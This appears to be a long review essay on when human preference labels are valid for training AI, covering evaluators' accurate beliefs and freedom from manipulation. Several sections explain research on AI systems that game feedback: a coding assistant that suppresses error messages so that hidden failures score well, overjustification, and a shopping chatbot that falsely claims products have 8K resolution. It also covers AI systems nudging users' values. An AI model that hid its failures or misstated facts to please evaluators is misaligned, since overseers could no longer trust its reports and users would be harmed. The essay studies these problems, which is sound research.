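Although the researchers disagree on other points, they find that answers hold steady in similar circumstances, and most of them include familiarity with the subject. Converse's stable respondents already cared about the issue, and List's steadiest traders were professional memorabilia dealers. An annotator may know one subject well, but a general-purpose queue can give her a tax question, a poem and a question about a stranger's divorce within ten minutes. Converse's findings suggest that her reliability on the tax question would be a poor guide to her reliability on the divorce question.

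Annotators get plenty of practice at judging answers, but they rarely experience the results of their choices. A trading-card dealer who makes a bad swap is left with the wrong card and finds out what it sells for. An annotator who prefers one three-day fasting plan to another will never follow it or hear from the user who did. Without that feedback, she can become faster and more consistent but get no closer to knowing what she or the user would want. When the answer is code, a developer could provide much of this feedback by letting her run it before she chooses.

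Of the conditions for settled preferences, annotation best meets concreteness, because two finished answers on a screen are far more definite than a question about the proper role of government. The options become less concrete when the instructions ask about something beyond the text. An annotator can see which of two replies to a bereaved user is shorter or better written, but to judge which would be more comforting, she has to imagine the person reading it.

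## Whether the evaluator must hold accurate beliefs

An evaluator who imagines how a bereaved user will take a reply, or what a three-day fast will do to someone, relies on beliefs that may be false. Under the truth condition, her judgement counts only if it rests on accurate beliefs about what she is judging.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, only one of which contains it. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If someone hands him box A, he gets what he asked for and is disappointed when he opens it. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

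Fred's request doesn't match what he wants, so it lacks validity. It is also unstable, although repeating the question wouldn't reveal this. Fred might ask for box A fifty times, however the question is worded, and change his mind only when someone tells him where the diamond is. Tests of stability usually don't give a person new information, so they can't detect a preference that depends on a false belief.

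In the standard theory of choice, a person values an option by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A false belief distorts the probabilities without changing how much the person values each outcome. Suppose two annotators both want to keep users safe, but one thinks that people with diabetes can fast for three days without risk. She prefers a fasting plan with no warning because it is shorter, while her colleague prefers the plan with a warning. Their labels conflict because their beliefs differ, so a developer who attributes the conflict to different values would be wrong.

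Many false beliefs don't affect an evaluator's labels. An annotator who thinks that Rayleigh was French can still tell which answer explains the colour of the sky. She can even reach the right label through a mistake, for example by rejecting a dose as too high when it is really too low. But the same mistake will lead her to reject the right dose when another answer gives it. The truth condition is most plausible if it covers only beliefs like this one, where correcting the belief would change her choices.

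### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers and economists defended versions of this idea long before preference labels existed, mostly as accounts of what is good for a person. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that come from factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Preference labels record preferences of this kind. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

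Harsanyi thought that social policy should satisfy people's true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those based on sadism or envy. A sadist may be well informed, so the exception implies that accurate beliefs don't make every preference worth satisfying.

Richard Brandt set a more demanding test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts, with nobody praising or criticising what she wants. Brandt insisted on vividness because people can know a fact without being affected by it, like a smoker who can recite the statistics on lung cancer and still wants to smoke. An annotator may likewise read in her instructions that confident answers are often wrong and still prefer confident answers.

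Peter Railton saw a problem with asking what the informed person would want for herself. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton asks instead what a fully informed Lonnie would want the real, ignorant Lonnie to want. The answer is clear fluids, which would help him.

When an informed evaluator judges AI outputs, it matters whether she is choosing for herself or for the user. Someone who knew everything about tax wouldn't need a chatbot to explain it, so she might rank a one-line answer above a thorough one. If she is choosing for someone who doesn't understand tax, she will prefer the thorough one. An informed evaluator therefore needs to know both the subject and what the user doesn't know about it.

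Yudkowsky took the idea much further in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposed goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Only part of this concerns false beliefs. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

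Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance is short when the extrapolation only tells Fred where the diamond is, since he would agree at once. At a long distance, Fred would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolation has several likely results, and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.

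He thinks that people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running others' lives for their own good. He would let an AI go further, but with strong precautions. It should require much more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a disaster, and it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess when spread and muddle are too great.

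### Whether full information is possible

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could hold the information these accounts require. To compare possible lives fairly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel the way they do only to someone who hasn't known the others. A member of a secluded religious community may be content partly because she has never seriously considered living elsewhere. Someone who joined with vivid memories of a hundred other careers could not have that experience. Sobel considered letting the person forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then have to hold and compare more than any human mind can. He also suggested that a perfectly informed adviser might regard her ordinary self as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage,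 and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argued that a person would need a very different memory, imagination and temperament to take in full information. The result might be someone else, and it isn't obvious why the original person should defer to a stranger's preferences just because the stranger developed from her.

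Even a little true information can change a preference without correcting any error. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that someone who vividly pictured her companions' digestion might no longer want to eat with them. Her original wish to eat with them would therefore fail Brandt's test, even though it did not rest on a mistake.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on Yudkowsky's proposal, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid. The scientist wonders whether a large enough random board could die out completely. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough to care about that question, it would be hard to say he had wanted the answer all along.

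Another difficulty is that an annotator's preferences might depend on the order in which she learns things. If she reads a persuasive defence of plain verse and then an equally persuasive defence of ornate verse, she will read the second with the first in mind. She might have developed different tastes if she had read them in the opposite order. Two idealised versions of the same annotator could therefore have the same information and prefer different poems.

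Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that something is valuable for a person because she would favour it after some process of idealisation. On this view, her idealised preferences make things valuable rather than detecting value that already exists. Without independent values to detect, it is hard to explain why one process should have more authority than another. A process might give her more facts, intelligence, willpower or empathy, and each could lead her to favour different things. Carlsmith imagines choosing between the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies, and considers the puppies a fairly safe choice because he can already see their appeal. He concludes that hypothetical selves can't determine what a person should value unless she chooses to let them.

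Defenders can answer some of these objections. Railton's informed adviser only has to want things for the ordinary person, not enjoy her life. But this doesn't help if the adviser pities her too much to advise well. Under Yudkowsky's precautions, the AI would act only where different extrapolations agree. This protects against arbitrary results, but there may not be enough agreement for the AI to do anything.

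The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can play different roles in a theory of a person's good. One such distinction, useful for feedback, is between information that shows a person which option contains what she already cares about and information that changes what she cares about. Telling Fred where the diamond is gives him only the first kind, and the objections about full information mostly concern the second.

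An evaluator of AI outputs usually needs only a few particular facts, such as whether a dose is correct or whether a program runs. If she had one wrong, she would accept the correction immediately, and it makes little difference whether she learns about the dose or the side effects first. The case for requiring accurate beliefs is strong when the requirement covers facts like these, but much weaker when meeting it would take an education. An annotator who spends a year studying poetry may come to despise the rhyming verse she used to enjoy, and there may be no fact about whether she corrected her taste or replaced it. A developer who wants the "informed" judgement of a poem has to decide which education counts.

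### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a simple fact can be out of an evaluator's reach. A chatbot may search the web or run software before it answers, while the person rating it sees only the reply or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. They keep the Bradley–Terry model but assume that the evaluator compares what she believes happened:

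P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is what she sees, s is a full history of what the system did, and G(s) is how good that history is by her own standards. B(s | o) is the probability she assigns to that history after seeing o, and the sum runs over all possible histories. The number β measures how consistently she chooses what she values more.

If the evaluator sees everything, enough comparisons determine the value of every history up to a constant, which is sufficient to identify the best behaviour. If she sees only part, a reward model fitted in the usual way learns V, which measures how good the history looks to her, and training then maximises V rather than the history's actual value.

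Suppose a coding assistant is installing a program. A success is worth +1 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is −1, and a failure whose error message the assistant has suppressed is −2, because the user finds out later and loses more time. An evaluator who sees a clean log is 90% sure that the installation succeeded. She therefore values the hidden failure at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and the visible failure at −1. If β is 1, she will choose the hidden failure about 85% of the time. If she could see what had happened in both cases, she would choose the visible failure about 73% of the time. Training on her labels favours the worse outcome, and collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 85%.

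She only has to think a clean log has more than a one in three chance of being a success for the hidden failure to score higher. A real success produces the same clean log, so it also scores 0.7. The assistant therefore scores no better by succeeding than by hiding a failure, and much worse by showing an error.

The evaluator's beliefs may be accurate when she labels but become inaccurate as training changes the assistant. If nine in ten clean logs come from successes when she labels, she should be 90% confident that a clean log came from a success. If training then teaches the assistant to hide its failures, that confidence becomes misplaced. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew precisely how the trained system behaves, and reasoned perfectly from this knowledge, would give correct feedback even if she observed nothing, though they consider this unrealistic. Real evaluators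 need accurate beliefs about both the system that wrote the outputs and the system that training will produce.

Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong. A system shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overrate it more than they would overrate the best possible system, and it looks better to them as a result. It shows overjustification if it gets evaluators to underrate it less than they would underrate the best system, but performs worse than that system because of what it does to impress them. They give the example of a doctoral student who meets her supervisor for an hour a week. She could explain the past week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour proving how much she has done, her supervisor will be better informed, but the project will suffer.

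Making an evaluator more sceptical doesn't always correct for misplaced trust, because an evaluator who is too suspicious encourages overjustification. Suppose a successful installation with a quiet log is worth +1, a successful one with pages of unnecessary log is worth +0.5, and skipping the installation is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks a quiet log has only a 10% chance of meaning success values it at 0.1, so she prefers the long log.

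Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are hard to avoid when each history always produces the same observation. A system that is optimal by appearances but not in reality must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal system that is not also optimal by appearances. The proof also assumes that evaluators' choices depend on expected value in the way the formula describes. People's choices don't follow the formula so neatly, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

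### Beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator may see everything a system did and still misjudge it because she is wrong about what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a clumsy car that learns to prefer it may go over the edge. An evaluator who overrates the car's ability can therefore cause an accident by labelling the cliff road as better.

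Dandekar and colleagues measure such a mistake with the quantity Q(s, a), the total reward that a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues in its usual way. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ at each step. The evaluator has some estimate of Q based on how well she thinks the system will behave. The mismatch, which they call agent-labeler disagreement, is

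δ = |Q_ideal(s, a) − Q_evaluator(s, a)|

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one an evaluator would need to hold for their labels to produce the best system that training could achieve from the given comparisons. This belief can differ from the most accurate belief about the system.

They prove that a mismatch of δ lowers the trained system's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the loss could be as much as 100 times the mismatch, so the bound is weak for long tasks. The proof also assumes that evaluators make no random errors and compare single steps, and that the trained system follows every label.

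The synthetic experiments used a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points, a 200-point penalty for each of two cliff squares, and a one-point penalty for each step elsewhere. To model an imperfect system, Dandekar and colleagues made it take random actions at a fixed rate. They generated labels from a simulated evaluator whose belief about that rate could be wrong. When the true rate was 50%, labels based on the correct belief gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed the system never acted at random. A system that never acted at random scored 7.92 when the evaluator's belief was correct and 3.47 when the evaluator thought it acted at random half the time.

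Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four true rates. But at a true rate of 10%, labels from an evaluator who wrongly assumed the system was flawless scored 3.11, while labels based on accurate beliefs scored 1.47. A false belief can produce more useful labels than an accurate one, though this happened only when the error was small.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs by asking participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group had first watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had seen neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded 113 who failed checks on attention and data quality, and analysed data from 46 people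 per group.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crashes is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person is. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary, less certain labels is unknown.

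The videos may also have made participants care more about safety, which can happen without any change in their estimate of what the car can do. Participants who saw the crashes did describe the car's skills less favourably afterwards, according to GPT-4's ratings of their comments. This supports the view that the videos changed their beliefs, but doesn't rule out the other explanation. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them how its latest version behaves. This would also help the evaluator with the clean log, as long as somebody else had checked what was behind a sample of such logs.

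### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A developer who can't correct an evaluator's mistaken beliefs might still account for them when interpreting the feedback. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, although the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observe that a developer who knew of this mistake could infer that the evaluators valued grasping, and reward grasping instead of the behaviour in the video.

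The same method can be tried on the installation example. The labels show that a clean log is worth 0.7 to the evaluator, if a visible failure counts as −1. Suppose the developer also knows that she is 90% sure a clean log means success. Writing S for the worth of a success and H for that of a hidden failure, he has

0.9 S + 0.1 H = 0.7

This holds if S is 1 and H is −2, but also if S is 0 and H is 7, in which case hiding a failure would be the best thing the assistant could do. Comparisons between clean logs and visible failures can't show which pair of values is correct, however many the evaluator makes. If she also judges some installations that a test has confirmed as successes, and her choices imply that they are worth 1, then H must be −2.

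Lang and colleagues describe the general form of this ambiguity. Two accounts of an evaluator's values can't be distinguished from her feedback if they differ only in ways that average out under her beliefs, yet the best behaviour under one may be terrible under the other. They tested ordinary RLHF and a method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs on four versions of two installation problems, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the other method found it in three cases. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained. It should also have remained in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

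The developer also has to estimate the evaluator's beliefs accurately. If he thinks she is 85% sure of a clean log when she is really 90% sure, the same calculation gives H = (0.7 − 0.85) / 0.15 = −1. Hidden failures then look no worse than visible ones, and with an estimate of 80% they look better. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about beliefs lead to small errors about values. How small the errors about beliefs must be depends on the case. Here a five-point error matters because the evaluator's score for a clean log depends so little on the value she assigns to hidden failures.

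The 2024 theory assumes that evaluators form a probability for every possible history of a task, which nobody does when the task is complicated. Lang and Forré instead suppose that evaluators notice features and add up how much they like each one. In their example, a child called Alice scores four stories, and the developer knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she finds in each. The developer can calculate from her scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 that she values those features at −2, 2, 1 and −1 respectively.

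The calculation fails for a feature that an evaluator never notices. If she reads several pieces of code and misses the only security flaw, her scores are equally consistent with disliking security flaws and liking them. Adding an example in which she does spot a flaw resolves this, even if she still misses the first one, provided that the developer knows she misses it. Evaluators can therefore be wrong about individual outputs and still supply usable labels. The method partly relaxes the requirement that the evaluator hold accurate beliefs, but it requires the developer to be right about what the evaluator believes.

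Lang and Forré suggest modeling the evaluator's beliefs with a large language model, whose internal representations would stand for the features of an output. To imitate the evaluator's limited understanding, a developer might instruct the model to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this part of their proposal speculative and have not tested it. It would work only if the model missed the same things as the evaluator, and a less capable model may well miss different ones.

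### Judging after the outcome

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking for judgements after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that an evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict its outcome, and that the advice can influence her prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the advice. As long as the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

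They tested it with a shopping assistant, among other tasks. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the product details, while the chatbot can. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $400 when a $300 television would have met the requirement gets 0.75. With immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training while this score fell. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, whereas the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

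The training labels came from a language model playing the customer, not from people. But Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
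| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one gave much worse advice. Their ratings of that chatbot fell by more than a point when they learned the facts. Their earlier ratings of it had no significant correlation with how well they had done. This is direct evidence for the truth condition in a case where people's beliefs depended on the system they were judging.

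However, the result comes from a favourable setting, because each participant had a definite requirement and the experimenters could check the purchase against a table of product details. A developer who simulates the aftermath of a divorce or a career change has no comparable record to check against. If the simulation is wrong, evaluators will make well-informed judgements about events that would not happen. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. This is true if the chatbot and the simulation are kept separate, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate. They accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate methods.

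Hindsight corrects only the false beliefs that the outcome exposes, and some consequences stay hidden even after the event. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that a product they had turned down would have suited them. Similarly, a security flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years, and in the meantime a user who sees the program running will rate the code highly.

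Knowing the outcome can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation that succeeds 95 times in 100, but it fails for this patient. The patient may judge the advice bad even though it was right given everything anyone knew at the time. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating many outcomes of the same advice and averaging the evaluations, which they can't do with a single real patient.

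When an evaluator is asked for her judgment matters most if the outcome changes her as well as informing her. A novelist who receives candid comments may be hurt that day, grateful after a year of rewriting, and bitter if no publisher takes the book. She can have accurate beliefs about the comments and their effects each time, so requiring accurate beliefs gives a developer no reason to prefer her judgment on one date over another.

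## Whether the evaluator must be judging as a free agent

A developer may have a reason to prefer the novelist's judgement on one date over another, depending on what happened to her in between. If a year of rewriting taught her how useful the comments were, there is good reason to replace her earlier judgement with her later one. That reason is much weaker if the chatbot spent the year flattering her, even if everything it told her was true. Under the agency condition, a judgement counts only if the person formed it by her own reasoning, while free of manipulation and able to revise it.

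Philosophers use different tests for agency. Some ask whether a person endorses her desires when she reflects on them, some ask how she acquired them, and others ask whether she had real alternatives. A person can pass one test and fail another, so a developer who wants "free" judgements has to decide which kind of freedom matters.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. He described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to act on this desire. Because he takes the drug against this second desire, Frankfurt concluded that he does not act of his own free will. On this view, a person's will is free when she can act on the desires she wants to act on.

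Some labels are flawed because they record a desire that the annotator doesn't want to guide her work. For example, an annotator near the end of her shift may pick the shorter answer without reading the longer one because she wants to go home, and be ashamed of doing so.

Frankfurt's test gives a strange result when someone else has shaped both a person's desires and her desires about them. A cult might make a recruit want to obey its leader and also want to be an obedient person. She then fully endorses her obedience, so she passes the test. Frankfurt later held that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire, which amounts to accepting this result.

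Gary Watson raised another difficulty in *Free Agency* (1975). The recruit's desire to be obedient is only one more desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent what she really wants. If it needs a third desire to support it, the third will need a fourth. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, but Watson considered this arbitrary.

### How a desire came about

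John Christman instead judged a desire by its history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that process without obstruction or self-deception. If the cult used drugs and sleepless nights, the recruit would probably have resisted had she seen what was going on, so her desire to obey would probably not count as her own.

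The same test seems to disqualify a pianist who loves playing now but fought every lesson when her parents made her practise as a child. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire when she reflected on how she came to have it. The pianist wouldn't, so she passes. But an indoctrinated cult recruit may look back on her indoctrination as a rescue, and then she passes too. To exclude her, Christman has to say that the cult has distorted her reflection, which requires an independent account of what separates distorting influences from educational ones.

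Annotators whose employer grades their work have a history of this kind. One annotator might be content to learn that months of grading had given her the company's taste in answers, because she sees this as learning a trade. Another might be dismayed to learn that the grading had mostly rewarded length. On Christman's later view, the second annotator's taste for long answers is not her own, even if both annotators label every pair the same way.

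### Choosing without alternatives

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people whose preferences similarly shrink to fit what is possible, through a process they don't notice. Elster called these preferences adaptive and distinguished them from preferences that people deliberately train themselves to have, as a Stoic might. He suggested testing whether a person is free both to have a thing and to go without it. If she is, her wanting it can't be the result of having no choice.

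The test works in only one direction. A woman whose government refuses her a passport may always have wanted to stay in her village, and would stay even if the border opened. In that case, her preference doesn't depend on being unable to leave.

Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against taking people's satisfaction at face value. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about their situation until they learned about it from a government programme. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure basic capabilities, such as bodily health, for everyone, whether or not people complain about lacking them.

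That reasoning is less convincing when a disabled woman says that her life is good. Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that dismissing such contentment as adaptive assumes that disability is bad for the person, which is the point in dispute.

Serene Khader questioned whether people with adaptive preferences lack agency. A wife who eats last and least may value her own health as much as anyone does, but may have calculated that she needs her in-laws' goodwill more than a larger meal. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably change it in better ones. Khader wants aid workers to discuss such preferences with the people who hold them rather than overrule them. Her approach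 respects the wife's reasoning, but it relies on a shared idea of flourishing, so it can't settle cases in which people disagree about what flourishing is.

An annotator can choose only among the answers the system wrote. If every answer she has seen for a year is full of caveats, she may come to like the ones with fewer caveats and stop wishing for a plain answer. Her standard would then have adapted to the answers she was shown, even though she was free to choose either one in each comparison.

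### Legitimate changes of value

When someone's tastes change, as the annotator's did after her year of studying poetry, some writers on AI ask how the change happened rather than whether it was a correction. In *1. Premise one* (2023), from a series on the "value change problem", Nora Ammann first argues that such changes are real. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, she says, so people sometimes meet situations about which they have no values yet and have to form some.

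Ammann doesn't count every change in what people want as a change in their values. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolate will lose interest when she learns that it is empty, but her values haven't changed. A genuine change in values could have gone another way. In Ammann's example, Clara first thinks of honesty as not saying false things and later decides that it also rules out misleading people without lying. She might instead have developed views about white lies, or about whether it matters if someone is honest only out of duty.

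Ammann calls some of these changes legitimate and others illegitimate, and compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps serving and ends up obsessed. All three have the same new value, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann suggests looking at how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have done so at any point, Elsa couldn't, and Finley's case is unclear because the algorithm was built to make a company money and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

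The requirement that people be able to change course is hard to reconcile with changes they have good reason to make irreversible. One critic compares such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann grants that her criterion would sometimes forbid a good change, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks abandoning it would risk far worse outcomes. Children are a harder case, because they direct very little of their own upbringing. Ammann leaves parenting and education to later work and treats her criterion as a starting point.

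She also counts preventing legitimate change as a harm. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she argues that turning a value into a metric narrows people's attention to whatever the metric covers. Students who chase grades may stop noticing curiosity, which grades don't measure. Annotation guidelines could have a similar effect. If annotators have to score accuracy, tone and formatting, they will get better at seeing those qualities and may never notice that an answer was also wise. They would agree with each other more, and the developer would be less likely to learn that the guidelines had left something out.

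### Counting the options that remain

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) focuses more on a person's future than on her past. It defines agency as having several valuable goals to choose from and being able to achieve the one she chooses. Her agency is the sum of f(g) over all the goals g open to her, where f(g) measures how much g contributes to her long-term well-being, taking into account whether she can achieve it.

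A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the loss of all the others. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI system score each possible action by

K′ = Σ U_i × f(g_i after the action)

where U_i is 1 if goal i is worth at least as much as before and a penalty factor ζ if it is worth less. Suppose a user has three possible careers worth 4, 3 and 3 to her. An assistant's advice would raise the first to 9 and cut the others to 1 each, so the plain sum would rise from 10 to 11. With ζ at 0.2, the score is 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.4, and the assistant should keep the advice to itself.

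However, the formula fails in the case it was most meant to exclude. If the advice raises the first career to 11 and eliminates the other two, the score is 11 whatever the value of ζ, because the penalty factor multiplies zero. The idea works if the penalty applies to the losses instead. Subtracting a fifth of each loss gives 11 − 0.2 × 6 = 9.8, which is below 10 again.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that a system trained only to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reduce their agency, and they illustrate this with small simulations. In the simplest, a person chooses at random among four actions with the same average reward. One gives 1 point every time, and the others give 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time and 100 points once in a hundred. An AI that only watched should have rated all four equally. But over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it ranked the 10-point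 action best 31% of the time and the 100-point action best only 18% of the time, because chance wins and losses kept changing its estimates.

When the person's values merely drifted at random, she went on choosing all four options at similar rates. When an AI also recommended the option it thought she valued most, and slightly raised that option's value to her, she ended up getting nearly all her reward from one option. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but nudges in a consistent direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value has typically moved about 100 from where it started, and 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in one direction add 50.

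The simulated AI was truthful and knew what the person valued, so neither lies nor misunderstanding explains the result. But the researchers assumed that a recommendation makes people value a thing more, and most of the result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that a small influence could be enough to produce this result, but it doesn't show that real systems have such an influence.

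Mitelut and colleagues also doubt that people would notice if they lost control, since they could still feel in control. They cite experiments suggesting that subliminal cues can give people a false sense of having caused something. If that is right, a developer can't check the agency condition by asking annotators whether they felt free.

### Limits on acceptable influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people construct their preferences through interaction, so any AI system they use a lot will influence what they want. They try to define which influence is acceptable. Their model divides a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to her identity, and abstract values. They propose that a system should improve her well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits.

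The system should not create too much conflict between the layers, as a job does when its long hours damage the family life its income was meant to support. The person should not reject what happened when she judges it by her preferences at the end of the period. The system should limit how far it shifts her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, and it should not increase the factual errors on which they depend. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

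These limits combine most of the older ideas. The requirement that she not reject the outcome is close to Frankfurt's endorsement and Christman's later test, and keeping options open is a version of having alternatives. The limit on factual error is a weaker form of the truth condition, since the system must not make her beliefs less accurate but may choose whether to improve them.

A system could meet the endorsement requirement by changing the person until she approves. The limit on how far it may shift her is supposed to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran define the shift at time t as

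Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

Here θ_t is the state of her preferences, π is the system's way of behaving, and π₀ is a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. E is the average over possible outcomes, and d measures distance. Δ must never exceed a set maximum, and its sum over time must stay within a separate limit.

Comparing averages can miss large changes in a person's views. Suppose a news app turns a political moderate into a left-wing zealot half the time and a right-wing zealot the other half. Her average position is still in the centre, so Δ is zero, even though the app radicalises her either way. Averaging the distances, instead of measuring the distance between the averages, would detect this change.

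The limits can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences can depend on mistaken folk theories and change when somebody corrects them. A system that corrected such a belief would reduce factual error but could exceed its budget for changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of that budget open, and say that their limits reflect normative choices and are not uniquely correct. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Nussbaum's villagers would be an example, since leaving their preferences alone would have done nothing for them.

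### Whether manipulation can be defined

All of these proposals need to distinguish influencing people well from manipulating them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI with brain-like motivations safe, doubts that anyone can define this distinction. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he attributes it to a mistaken picture of free will. In everyday thinking, a person's true self causes her choices and nothing causes the self. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If nobody interfered, they trace it no further than Ahmed.

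But Ahmed's desires have causes too, including his upbringing, his hormones and what other people have told him. The better someone can predict him, the less sense it makes to stop tracing causes at his will. A very capable AI could predict him well, so Byrnes expects that it would have little use for the concept and that a rule against manipulation would not restrain it. He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" are often words for the same behaviour, depending on whether the speaker approves. For example, people buy books on how to win friends and influence people, but the same advice would appeal to them less if it were called manipulation.

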